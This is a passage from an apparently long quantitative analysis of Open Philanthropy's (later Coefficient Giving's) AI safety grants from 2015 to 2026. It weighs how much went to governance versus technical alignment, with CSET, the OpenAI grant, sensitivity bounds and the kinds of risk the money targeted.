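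The least certain assumption is when CSET's August 2021 grant of $38.92 million began, because CSET gave an end date of 2025, which suggests a later start. If the term began in January 2022 or after, none of the grant counts toward 2019 to 2021, and governance's overall share falls to 65%. If all of CSET's AI money is instead divided evenly over the seven years from 2019 to 2025, $43.7 million falls within the period and governance's share is 69%.

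A more serious weakness is that the formula covers only grants made from 2019 onwards, so it omits older grants that recipients were still spending. CHAI's launch grant was worth about $1.1 million a year until 2021, and MIRI's 2017 grant was worth $1.25 million a year until 2020. Adding just these two would more than double the 2019 technical figure of $1.8 million, which is low mainly because the list starts that year.

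### Counting grants

Counting grants gives each one the same weight, so it measures how often the staff chose each kind of work. Of the 69 grants counted, 29 were for governance and 40 for technical alignment, so governance's share was 42%.

| Year | Governance grants | Technical grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 7 |
| 2020 | 15 | 8 |
| 2021 | 13 | 25 |
| All three | 29 | 40 |

Governance received 22% of the money in 2020 but nearly two-thirds of the grants. Open Philanthropy made many small governance awards that year, including planning grants to institutions it had not funded for this work before. In 2021, the robustness round accounted for almost half of the technical grants.

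Counting grants gives small awards the same weight as large ones. Good Ventures lists $370 for Smitha Milli, one of the AI fellows, to support a workshop on participatory approaches to machine learning. CSET's launch grant was about 149,000 times larger, but both count as one grant each. Leaving out awards below $100,000 gives 20 governance grants and 34 technical ones, a governance share of 37%. Among awards of $1 million or more, four were for governance, three of them to CSET, and 12 were for technical work.

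The count also depends on how Open Philanthropy groups its grants. It lists Redwood's four grants as one entry and the three SERI MATS grants as another. Counting these seven grants separately gives 29 to 45, so the smaller group makes up 39% of the total.

Typical grant sizes differ less than the totals do. The median governance grant was $246,564, the amount of the Georgetown policy fellowship, and the median technical grant was $330,000. The average governance grant was larger than the average technical grant, at $3.8 million compared with $1.3 million, because CSET's three grants raise the governance average. Without them, the governance median falls to about $134,000.

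The technical median depends little on the robustness round, in which five grants were within $1,000 of $330,000. Removing all 12 robustness grants moves the median only to about $338,000. A typical technical award was larger than a typical governance award even with CSET included.

### Lower and upper bounds

Some grants could reasonably have been put in the other category. One way to test how much these choices affect the shares is to count every doubtful grant as technical, recalculate, and then do the same for governance.

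About $0.77 million now under governance could arguably be technical:

- the two Hypermind forecasting contracts, $268,304
- BERI's grant for AI safety standards, $300,000, and the related $25,000 for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity
- AI Impacts and the AI Index, $128,000
- the Lohn and RAND work on assurance, $45,751

The standards grants, for example, are hard to classify. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* says the money supports both developing and implementing standards. Someone writing a standard for testing a model may spend most of their time on technical questions, even though the result is a norm.

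About $0.98 million could move the other way. This includes BERI's general support, the Berryville security project, the money for Russell's book, and the two Montréal grants, whose titles give little information about the research. The largest remaining item is $210,000 for stipends at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's 2021 summer fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts it under the AI programme, but the funder describes it only as part of work on global catastrophic risks. The tally counts it as technical because the same initiative helped run SERI MATS, but some of the students may well have studied policy or pandemics.

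A further $3.1 million comes from grants outside the tally that had some connection with AI.

| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, doctoral positions (2020) | $939,263 |
| Scholarships on global catastrophic risks (2019) | $547,800 |
| University of Maryland, policy fellowships (2021) | $483,880 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, operating costs (2021) | $400,000 |
| Bit by Bit Coding, courses on neural networks (2021) | $250,275 |
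| Jade Leung, governance researcher (2020) | $180,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, educational materials (2020) | $176,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, general support (2019) | $100,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, survey of economists (2021) | $30,000 |

Two of these nearly qualify for the main tally. Good Ventures tags the doctoral positions with both AI and biosecurity, and it tags the Future of Life Institute's 2019 grant with AI. But both institutes studied several kinds of catastrophe, so probably only part of the money concerned AI. The case for including the educational materials is clearer, because Open Philanthropy meant them to cover AI risk and they are excluded only because of their heading.

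| | Governance share | Share without CSET |
|---|---|---|
| All doubtful money counted as technical | 66% | 12% |
| Main tally | 68% | 14% |
| All doubtful money counted as governance | 69% | 20% |

The doubtful grants are too small to matter when CSET is included, but they matter more without it, because governance grants then total only $8.3 million and a few hundred thousand dollars can move the share by a point. Without CSET, governance's share is 0% to 7% for 2019, 20% to 29% for 2020 and 11% to 18% for 2021, depending on how the doubtful grants are classified. Reclassifying them therefore can't reverse the fall between 2020 and 2021 under award-date accounting. Spread accounting does reverse it, so how the grants are dated matters more here than how they are classified.

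These bounds leave out the $7,993,780 for forecasting platforms at the University of Maryland. Counting it as governance would raise the upper bound to 71% with CSET and 29% without. The bounds also leave out the grants to 80,000 Hours, whose AI share is unknown.

Some of CSET's money may have paid for other work. Excluding a tenth of it from the calculation, about the most that would be consistent with Muehlhauser's rating, would bring the overall governance share to 66%.

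### Should CSET count?

CSET received 63% of all the money in the tally, so governance's share is 68% if CSET is included and 14% if it is not.

The case for including the CSET launch grant is that Open Philanthropy did spend the money. The grant was the programme's largest decision in these years, and the funder considered it carefully and published its reasons and reservations. It funded CSET twice more in 2021, after seeing two years of results. When a funder makes a few very large grants, they are the main evidence of its priorities, so the grants that remain after excluding the largest one would not be typical of its spending.

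Removing the largest governance recipient, CSET, but keeping the largest technical one, CHAI, also makes the comparison lopsided. Removing both gives a governance share of 18%, as does removing the three largest recipients on each side. That is slightly higher than the share with only CSET removed, but still far below the technical share.

The case for leaving CSET out is that three grants to one organisation, all investigated by Muehlhauser, are weak evidence of a general preference for governance. The launch also depended heavily on Matheny. If he had taken another job in 2018, governance might have received well under a fifth of the money, even with the staff's beliefs about AI unchanged. A claim that concern was moving from one kind of risk to another needs a pattern across many decisions, which CSET's grants cannot provide, however large they were.

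The 14% is also an imperfect measure of interest in governance, because Open Philanthropy had a reason to turn down governance projects that applied less often to technical ones. Muehlhauser called this reason "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether a project's success would do good or harm. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. Open Philanthropy had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in its grants to machine learning researchers. A funder could therefore worry a lot about misuse or arms races and still find few governance projects worth funding.

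The 68% figure covers all the grant money. Excluding CSET lowers it to 14%, which is better evidence of whether Open Philanthropy's other choices favoured governance.

### What holds under every method

With CSET included, governance received about two-thirds of the money, with estimates from 65% to 69%, or 71% if the Maryland forecasting platforms count as AI governance. Without CSET, technical work received at least 80%, or 71% if the platforms count as governance. Over the three years, technical grants outnumbered governance grants and had a larger median size, though there were more governance grants in 2020.

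By award date, technical funding grew each year, from $8.2 million in 2019 to $12.3 million in 2020 and $31.0 million in 2021, and moving the doubtful grants does not change that order. The governance share did not change as consistently. With CSET included, it fell and then partly recovered, both by award date and in the spread figures. Without CSET, it rose and then fell by award date, but rose each year in the spread figures.

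## Comparing the years before and after

Governance made up about 5% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants by value from 2015 to 2018 and 68% from 2019 to 2021. Two recipients account for most of this change. OpenAI received more than half of the money in the first period, and CSET received more than half in the second. Without those two, governance's share is 12% in the first period and 14% in the second.

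### The grants of 2015 to 2018

The AI grants awarded in these four years total about $55 million, and they are sorted by the same rule as the later grants. Six recipients received about $43.5 million of that.

| Recipient | Award year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30,000,000 |
| CHAI | 2016 | $5,555,550 |
| MIRI | 2016 and 2017 | $4,250,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | $1,995,425 |
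| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | 2017 | $1,337,600 |
| BERI | 2017 | $403,890 |

All of these except OpenAI count as technical. BERI's money supported its work with CHAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) fits the technical category less well. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists the grant under AI, and Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of it supported governance, but FHI also studied risks unrelated to AI.

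About $3 million was clearly for governance. This is the total of the seven grants from these years that Muehlhauser rated above 90% in his table for Open Philanthropy. The first, in 2016, supported Robin Hanson at George Mason University. In 2017 Open Philanthropy funded Allan Dafoe at Yale, Edward Parson and Richard Re at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Richard Danzig at CNAS. In 2018 it funded Dafoe again, now at FHI, renewed Danzig's grant and began supporting the Wilson Center's seminars.

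Several of these people and institutions were important from 2019 to 2021. Dafoe directed GovAI, Danzig's *Technology Roulette* formed part of the case for CSET, and the Wilson Center received more governance money than any grantee except CSET and GovAI. Open Philanthropy's interest in governance therefore began on a small scale well before January 2019.

A March 2019 press report allows a rough check of the $55 million baseline. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's AI giving to date at over $110 million, including a separate $55 million for CSET. Open Philanthropy had also awarded $250,000 for CHAI's engineers in January 2019 and $2.65 million to MIRI in February. Adding these three grants to the baseline gives just under $113 million, which fits the published figure. This makes a large omission unlikely, but the check would not reveal an error of a few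 million dollars, and Inside Philanthropy may have taken its number from Open Philanthropy's own list.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million ($10 million a year for three years) for OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The money was general support, but as part of the arrangement Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money.

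The OpenAI grant fits neither category well. The tally counts it as technical because it classifies general support by the recipient's main work, and Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes most of OpenAI's work as advancing the state of the art in technical AI research. But making AI more capable is not the same as making it safe, so much of the money may have paid for research that is neither alignment nor governance.

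The grant could also be counted as governance, because a seat on the board of a leading AI developer gives a funder some influence over an institution that shapes how people build AI. Open Philanthropy wanted that influence more than any particular research. Muehlhauser estimated governance's share of the grant at between 35% and 90%, a range wide enough to change the baseline enormously.

| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | Governance ($m) | Other AI work ($m) | Governance share |
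|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as technical | 3 | 52 | 5% |
| Left out | 3 | 22 | 12% |
| 35% governance | 13.5 | 41.5 | 25% |
| 90% governance | 30 | 25 | 55% |
| Counted as governance | 33 | 22 | 60% |

Governance's share before 2019 was either 5% or 60%, depending on how one grant is counted. The increase after 2018 is more than twelvefold from the lower figure and modest from the higher one.

This comparison is most useful without the OpenAI grant, which bought a relationship with one company at one moment and is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy chose among ordinary applicants. The same reasoning applies to CSET. With both removed, annual funding rose from about $0.75 million to $2.8 million for governance and from about $5.5 million to $17 million for technical work. Governance grew slightly faster proportionally, but from a very low base.

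The OpenAI grant also affects the later period when grants are spread over the years they cover. At $10 million a year from March 2017, about $11.7 million of it falls between January 2019 and February 2020. The spread figures for 2019 to 2021 left out this money and other older grants. Counting the $11.7 million as technical lowers governance's share for those three years from 68% to 58%.

The effect is greatest in 2019, when governance had $11.0 million available and technical work seemed to have only $1.8 million. Adding OpenAI's $10 million for that year and the money CHAI and MIRI were still receiving from older grants raises the technical figure to about $14.2 million and lowers governance's share from 86% to 44%. This leaves out some older governance grants, but they are too small to bring the share back near 86%. In 2019, the year CSET launched, Open Philanthropy's grantees probably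 had about as much to spend on technical research as on governance, if OpenAI's work counts as technical.

### Grants in 2022

The AI grants listed for 2022 total about $72 million, well above the average of $54 million a year for 2019 to 2021. Five entries make up two-thirds of the 2022 total.

| Grant | Amount | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment projects with deep learning systems | $14,459,002 | Technical |
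| MIT, research on AI trends (Neil Thompson) | $13,277,348 | Governance |
| Redwood Research | $10,700,000 | Technical |
| Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 | Technical |
| CNAS, work on AI governance | $4,816,710 | Governance |

The largest entry has no named recipient. It probably combines many awards from the request for proposals that closed in January 2022, so Redwood was the largest single technical recipient and MIT was the largest overall. MIT's money had to last four years and Redwood's only 18 months, so Redwood could spend about twice as much a year.

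CNAS received almost 20 times as much in this one award as in its three awards of 2020 and 2021 combined. Open Philanthropy was now following some of its small trial awards with much larger ones. New governance recipients included the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ($597,717) and the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung ($444,000).

Sorting the whole 2022 list by the tally's rule gives about $27 million for governance and $45 million for technical work.

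| Period | Largest recipient | Governance share | Share without that recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | OpenAI | 5% | 12% |
| 2019–2021 | CSET | 68% | 14% |
| 2022 | MIT | 37% | 23% |

Governance's overall share fell by almost half after 2021, but its share excluding the largest recipient rose to 23% in 2022. The 2022 figures depend on whether research into AI trends counts as governance. Epoch, a group that tracks AI development, received $1.96 million that year, and counting it as technical would lower the 23% to 20%, still higher than in either earlier period.

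### What counts as technical in 2024

Thomas Barnes counted $28 million in technical grants for 2024 and found that 68% of the money, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and a benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models.

Open Philanthropy's own totals are higher, but they also show the importance of testing. It reported committing roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and said that about $25 million had gone to better benchmarks for agents built on language models. Barnes's total is smaller, as one would expect from a count made before Open Philanthropy had published all of that year's grants.

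These benchmarks are hard to classify, which complicates the comparison over time. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of them to judge whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. Building such a test is technical research, but the results mainly inform people who decide whether a model is safe to release. The tally includes Stanford's AI Index under governance for a similar reason. Classifying the benchmarks the same way would move about half of Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical spending to governance.

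Open Philanthropy's review gives no matching total for governance, so nobody can use it to calculate a share for 2024. That year, Open Philanthropy launched its first open request for governance proposals. The programme page lists six subjects, including law, international governance, the policies of AI companies, and "technical AI governance". The last of these shows how much technical and governance work had come to overlap.

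Open Philanthropy also concluded that it had expanded technical funding too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff. It announced a request for technical proposals worth at least $40 million. Because it described its low technical spending five years later as a mistake, it is unlikely to have begun a lasting move away from technical work in 2019.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Technical safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The money funded more than 200 grants. In March 2026, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

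In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than twice the tally for 2019 to 2021.

These totals cover technical research and other work, including computer security and training programmes. If they include the technical figures from Berger's letter, technical safety rose from 27% of the total in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Coefficient Giving has not published how much of its AI money goes to governance.

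The *ai safety funder bulletin*, an outside source, put Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. The $49 million difference between this estimate and the $351 million is not a measure of governance grants, because the two figures cover different sets of grants. The estimate leaves out nonpublic grants and includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

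The funder now divides its work by aim instead. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes three aims: making AI capabilities more visible, developing safeguards, and building the field's capacity. Each includes both technical and policy work. Safeguards, for instance, include methods for detecting bad behaviour in a model and laws requiring developers to adopt safety practices.

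Individual awards show that governance funding continued to grow. Good Ventures lists $8,324,325 for CNAS and $2,800,000 for GovAI in June 2025. GovAI had already received $2,995,207 in two grants that February. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* places those two grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks", although their description refers to the AI programme. GovAI received almost twice as much in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2019 to 2021, but a search of the AI heading would find only about half of the 2025 total.

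Open Philanthropy also funded Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, after he became president of RAND. It gave RAND $6 million to spend at his discretion, following an earlier award in July 2024. Matheny allocated the money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

A small sample of recent grants can be misleading. Good Ventures lists ten AI grants for June 2025, worth $16.3 million. Governance received 68% of that money, the same share as in 2019 to 2021, because CNAS alone received half. Yet technical safety funding more than tripled in 2025.

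The largest awards since then have mostly been technical. In September 2025 the research group FAR.AI received $28,675,000 over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The money was mainly to expand its technical team, but it also paid for a governance team, so a tally that assigns each grant to a single category would miss the governance spending.

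In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. This was its largest AI safety grant ever and roughly equalled all the AI grants of 2019 to 2021 combined. Redwood received more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch received $68 million over three. Epoch's grant counts as governance under the tally's rule, though part of it will pay for benchmarks.

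### Whether 2019 was a turning point

The turn towards governance does not seem to have lasted beyond 2021. Governance's share fell to 37% in 2022, and the largest award of 2026 went to alignment research. When the funder renamed the AI programme in October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) said that its core priorities had not changed and that it would keep supporting both kinds of work.

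Governance funding did not shrink back after 2021, so "a temporary rise" does not describe the period well either. Open Philanthropy gave governance $8.3 million from 2019 to 2021 and about $13.5 million in 2022 alone, excluding the largest recipient in each period. CNAS and GovAI later received more than they had in the 2019 to 2021 tally.

Three grants to CSET produced most of the apparent jump in governance's share, and the OpenAI grant made governance's starting share look lower than it otherwise would. Excluding these grants, governance funding grew from a small base, somewhat faster than technical funding until at least 2022.

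That growth appears to have come later if measured by the number of grants rather than by CSET's launch. Muehlhauser rated three grants from 2017 as more than 90% governance, three from 2018, one from 2019 and 14 from 2020. Open Philanthropy made its largest governance award in 2019 but did not begin funding a wide range of governance projects until 2020.

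## Which risks the money was meant to reduce

Open Philanthropy named a particular kind of risk for only about $11 million of the $162 million in the tally. More than half of the governance money in that $11 million was for preventing accidents, and more than half of the technical money was for studying how attackers fool or manipulate AI systems. This differs from the expected pattern, in which governance work addresses misuse and structural risk and technical work addresses misalignment.

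Either kind of work can address any of these risks. For example, if an army buys unreliable software, better rules for testing may reduce the risk of accidents sooner than better algorithms would.

### Sorting the grants by purpose

In the table, each low figure counts grants whose published purpose concerned only that kind of risk. The high figure adds grants that someone could reasonably include. Misalignment and accidents share a row because Open Philanthropy often wrote only "AI safety", which covers both.

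| Kind of risk | Governance | Clearest governance cases | Technical | Clearest technical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment or accident | $0.9m to $56.1m | WestExec, Lohn, RAND, AI safety standards | $3.8m to $44.8m | Liang, Steinhardt, Maddison, Perez, SERI MATS, Minecraft contest |
| Misuse | $0 to $0.8m | None | $0.15m to $5.5m | Berryville Institute |
| Structural | $0.5m to $55.7m | CNAS group on military AI, CISAC on strategic stability | $0 | None |
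| Unspecified | $53.4m to $108.7m | CSET's 2021 grants, GovAI, Wilson Center | $6.7m to $42.2m | Fellowship |

A few large grants account for most of the gap between the low and high figures. CSET's $55 million launch grant is in the high figures for both accidents and structural risk. The $35.5 million for CHAI, MIRI, Redwood and Ought was mostly general support, but it is in the high figure for misalignment because that was those organisations' main subject. The $5.4 million robustness round of 2021 is in the high figures for both accidents and misuse. Since a grant can appear more than once, the high figures add up to more than the total.

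The unspecified money comes to between $60 million (37% of the tally) and $151 million (93%).

### Testing and reliability

The governance grants most clearly aimed at accidents funded work on how to show that a machine learning system is reliable. Open Philanthropy gave $15,000 for *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), which compared the error rates of AI systems with the failure rates that safety standards allow in aircraft, cars and other dangerous machinery.

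Aviation standards allow roughly one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems and one in a billion hours for the most critical. The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than 1% of images, even with five guesses at each. A classifier that checks ten images a second checks 36 million in a thousand hours, so even the most lenient aviation standard would allow it only one mistake in 36 million images. At 98% accuracy, it would make 720 mistakes an hour.

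Those error rates apply when the new images resemble the ones the classifier learned from. To test what happens when they don't, Lohn degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or covering parts of them, and ran them through five standard networks. Accuracy usually fell gradually as the images got worse. Lohn concluded that the usual complaint that AI is "brittle" was somewhat unfair, because the networks kept some of their ability in poor conditions, but that they were too unreliable for critical uses even in good conditions.

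The paper is about accidents rather than misalignment, since a network that misreads a blurred photograph isn't pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Lohn also mostly set aside deliberate attacks, arguing that nobody calls cars brittle because a vandal can drain the brake fluid, and that laws also deter attackers.

WestExec's report addressed the same problem inside the Defense Department. Open Philanthropy's contract was meant to improve the department's testing and verification of deep learning systems. Michèle Flournoy, a former Under Secretary of Defense, wrote the report with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz. According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, they proposed a coordinating body for testing in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, more research with industry and universities, and a safety framework whose requirements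 depend on the risk. At the launch, Chefitz said the military could learn from accidents with self-driving cars without repeating them.

Flournoy also warned that enemies would try to poison the data or make systems malfunction, and wanted the department to pay for "red-teaming", in which testers play the attacker. The high figure for misuse therefore includes the contract. But the main concern was whether the systems would work, so it is counted under accidents in the low figures.

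CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing* could even have increased a different risk. It argued that better testing would build trust in AI and so speed up its deployment. If rival militaries hurried to keep up, fewer malfunctions might come with a faster arms race. The table records what each grant was for, which can be quite different from its effects.

The $325,000 for standards also falls under accidents and misalignment. Open Philanthropy gave BERI its share for "AI safety standards" that might reduce risks from advanced AI, and did not mention criminals or competition between states. This classification is less certain for the $25,000 given to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, because it funded the centre's AI Security Initiative, whose work may also have dealt with attackers.

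### Accidents and competition between states

Three planning awards from 2020 don't fit into a single risk category. CISAC received one to explore projects on "AI accident risk in the context of technology competition", and Open Philanthropy used the same words for its award to CSIS. Open Philanthropy said the contract with Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel was for projects on accident risk "and technology competition".

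Competition can make accidents more likely even if nobody wants one. Suppose two countries are developing the same military system, and each could make it safer with another year of testing. Each may skip that year because it expects the other to. A better testing method would help only if they used it, and neither has much reason to unless the other does too. If an accident followed, its cause would be structural. The phrase "in the context of" suggests that accidents were the main concern and competition the setting, but that wording is too slight a basis for classifying the three awards, worth $210,307, so they appear only in the high figures.

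The description of CISAC's next award no longer mentioned accidents. According to Longterm Wiki, the $365,361 was for work on strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have no strong reason to strike first. This work addresses structural risk of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. The amount failed Longterm Wiki's source check, so more than three-quarters of the low figure for structural risk depends on a doubtful number.

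The rest of that low figure is the $101,187 for CNAS's working group on military AI. The group was looking for ways to prevent "miscalculation and conflict between states", in Open Philanthropy's words. States can miscalculate without anyone intending a war, which is a reason not to class the grant as misuse, even though a weapon is a deliberate use of technology to cause harm. CNAS's other two awards were for projects on "AI and security" and, according to Open Philanthropy, for possible projects on "AI governance". Neither description includes a risk, so CNAS's three grants fall into two rows.

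No governance grant in the tally was specifically for preventing misuse. The closest was the Georgetown fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. Some of its fellows probably worked on AI-assisted hacking, but Open Philanthropy stated only the field of study.

### Technical work against attackers

The robustness grants mix risks in a similar way. They funded research on deliberate attempts to fool a model, which most obviously helps people whose models might be attacked. But Open Philanthropy said the purpose was to improve "AI safety", for example in its grants to Madry, Kolter and Tsipras.

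Both descriptions can be correct. Lohn treated attacks as part of a wider problem with how models perform on inputs unlike their training data. A common defence is to add altered examples to the training data so that they are no longer unfamiliar, and wider training data can also help with ordinary surprises such as bad weather. Redwood used attacks in much the same way, to search for passages that its injury filter missed. Its researchers wanted to find rare failures before they mattered, and didn't expect criminals to attack a fiction generator.

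The benefits may still be unequal. Lohn noted that defences against attack often fail once the attacker changes tactics, whereas snow that interferes with a camera doesn't adapt. A technique could therefore make a model much more reliable in everyday use but do little to stop a determined opponent. This is some reason to class the robustness round mainly under accidents, as Open Philanthropy's wording also suggests, even though the round's topic was attacks.

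Counting any of this work as "misuse" also requires a broad definition. The table includes all deliberate harm, whether someone uses a language model to write phishing emails or attacks another person's AI, for example by putting stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Under a stricter definition that excluded such attacks, the technical figure for misuse would be close to zero.

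The Berryville project is the only technical grant in the low figure. Open Philanthropy hoped it would advance the field of machine learning security and did not mention safety more generally. However, Open Philanthropy explained its earlier security gift to Stanford by saying that such work helps models do "the right thing", and the same reasoning would justify moving Berryville's $150,000 to the accident row.

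Some technical grants are easy to classify by risk. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* says Liang's $1.5 million was for research on "AI safety and alignment", and Perez's project was explicitly about misalignment. Steinhardt's grant covered both robustness and how machines learn people's values, so it belongs in the shared row for accidents and misalignment, though this doesn't show how much went to each.

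### What CSET published

The whole distribution depends on CSET, whose three grants are worth almost twice as much as all the technical grants together. When Open Philanthropy explained the launch grant, it said that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or "emergent effects", such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes. It took the term "emergent effects" from Danzig, who used it for properties that appear in a whole system but in none of its parts, and gave the First World War as his example. This idea is very close to structural risk. Open Philanthropy also mentioned deliberate misuse, but only in a general passage about why it funded work on AI.

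So the funder had at least two kinds of risk in mind and did not divide the money between them. CSET's publications are a way to find out what the money bought. A sample of 39 reports and data briefs from 2019 to 2021, sorted by the short descriptions that CSET gives them, looks like this:

| Main topic | Publications |
|---|---|
| Workers, students and immigration | 9 |
| Investment, companies and research output | 9 |
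| China's technology programmes and companies | 8 |
| American innovation policy, chips and alliances | 6 |
| Accidents | 2 |
| Misuse and attacks | 2 |
| Structural risk | 2 |
| How to classify AI systems | 1 |

The sample includes 36 publications from five periods between June 2020 and November 2021, listed in CSET's *Reports* and an earlier version of that list, *Publications*. The other three date from 2019. The sample leaves out translations, short data snapshots and formal comments to government agencies.

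Six of the 39 publications, or 15%, are mainly about a recognisable kind of risk. Two of them cover accidents. *AI Accidents*, by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, describes realistic future malfunctions and policies to reduce them, and *Trusted Partners* is about soldiers who trust machines too much or too little. Another two cover misuse. *Poison in the Well*, by Andrew Lohn, is about attackers who tamper with the datasets and models that developers download. Lohn had left attacks out of his paper for Open Philanthropy the year before. The other publication on misuse, which CSET released in March 2021, traces links between six Chinese universities and state-sponsored hackers.

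*AI Verification* examined how inspectors might check compliance with limits on military AI, and is the clearer of the two examples of work on structural risks. *National Power After AI* examined how AI could change competition between great powers, but it also looked for lessons that would help the United States compete with authoritarian governments.

Two more publications are borderline. CSET's study of how to classify AI systems was partly meant to help people assess risks, and a paper on alliances was partly meant to protect against "digital authoritarianism", which is misuse by governments. Counting both raises the share to 21%.

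Much of the remainder is about whether the United States has enough skilled people and how its position compares with China's. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold 2019), one of CSET's first papers, was published in September 2019. Its lead author, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped introduce the idea of structural risk earlier that year. By December 2019, CSET had also published reports on China's public spending on AI research and on how the United States and its allies could keep their advantage in AI chips. In mid-2020 it published studies of what the United States could learn from other countries' immigration policies and of Chinese professional associations abroad. In spring 2021 it examined the American AI workforce and India's potential in AI.

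CSET's review of its first three years gives a similar impression. It highlighted topics including skilled immigration, the AI workforce and semiconductor supply chains. Murdick listed treaty verification and AI assurance among the subjects on which he was excited to try partnerships, which suggests they were still minor parts of the programme.

The sample is less than a quarter the size of the 165 reports that CSET counted in those three years, and it includes little from 2019. A report on chips may contain a chapter on arms races that its short description omits. CSET also briefed officials and testified to Congress, and may have covered different subjects there. The true proportion could easily be 10% or 30%, but this sample would be very unlikely if CSET had worked mostly on accidents or arms races.

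Muehlhauser offered another reason to put CSET under structural risk. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 post on governance, he gave "great power technology competition" as an example of the issues on which CSET and the Wilson Center could inform governments. Many structural risks arise when great powers compete. But advice on competition can focus on how to win, and much of CSET's work on talent and chips was about keeping an American lead.

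### General support

Most of the unspecified money is unspecified because it was general support. A funder that lets the recipient choose the work can't also promise that the work will address a particular risk. CSET published more than ten analyses of semiconductor supply chains, a success it credited partly to its researchers' freedom to choose topics that others had not yet recognised as important. A grant restricted to work on accidents would probably have excluded those studies.

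Even a full set of CSET's accounts would not show which risks Open Philanthropy's money was meant to reduce. CSET recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. Such controls might keep powerful AI from a government that would misuse it, or they might worsen an arms race by convincing that government that it was under threat. The accounts could show what the chip research cost, but not which risk to count it under. CSET also had other funders, including the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. If Hewlett paid for a study of immigration, that freed Open Philanthropy's money for other work, so nobody can match each funder's money to particular reports.

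General support grants are easier to assign to a risk when the recipient has a narrow purpose. MIRI could spend its grants as it liked, but almost anything it chose would have been about misalignment. The same is broadly true of CHAI, Redwood and Ought. So it is reasonable to count these four organizations' money under misalignment and leave CSET's as unspecified, even though much of the money in both cases was unrestricted.

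This sorting leaves $115 million, or 71% of the tally, unspecified, and CSET received $102 million of that. About $40 million of the other $46 million was for misalignment or accidents alone. Another $5.6 million, mainly from the robustness round, was for work on two kinds of risk. About $0.6 million was for misuse or structural risk alone.

CSET's money could change that order. If its spending followed the sample of publications, about $5 million would go to each of accidents, misuse and structural risk, and misalignment and accidents would still lead by roughly four to one. Misuse and structural risk would together need about 39% of CSET's money to catch up, compared with their 10% share of the publications in the sample. Counting the whole launch grant as structural, based on Open Philanthropy's remarks about arms races, would be enough to put them above 39%.

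## Whether the grants show a change of belief

If Open Philanthropy's staff had grown less worried about misalignment between 2019 and 2021, technical funding should have fallen, or at least stopped growing. Governance funding should have spread to many recipients, because a general change of priorities would affect more than one decision. The staff should also have started citing misuse or structural risk as their reason for making grants. Only the prediction about governance recipients was reasonably accurate, and a growing budget would also explain that result.

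### Checking the predictions

By award date, technical funding rose every year and was almost four times as high in 2021 as in 2019. If older grants that were still running are counted, the money technical groups had to spend appears to fall, from about $14.2 million in 2019 to $11.8 million in the spread figures for 2021. But $10 million of the 2019 money was OpenAI's, and much of that may have paid for research unrelated to safety. Without that $10 million, the amount rose from about $4.2 million to at least $11.8 million.

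Open Philanthropy added governance recipients, going from one award in 2019 to more than a dozen in each of the next two years. But most of these awards were small, and technical funding also spread to more recipients over the same period.

The stated reasons fit the prediction worst. Only seven governance grants had a published purpose that clearly concerned a single kind of risk: five were about accidents or misalignment, two were about structural risk and none was about misuse. This is weak evidence on its own, since the descriptions are short and Open Philanthropy reused much of their wording, so staff could have changed their minds about the main danger without changing the standard text.

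### Why governance spending jumped

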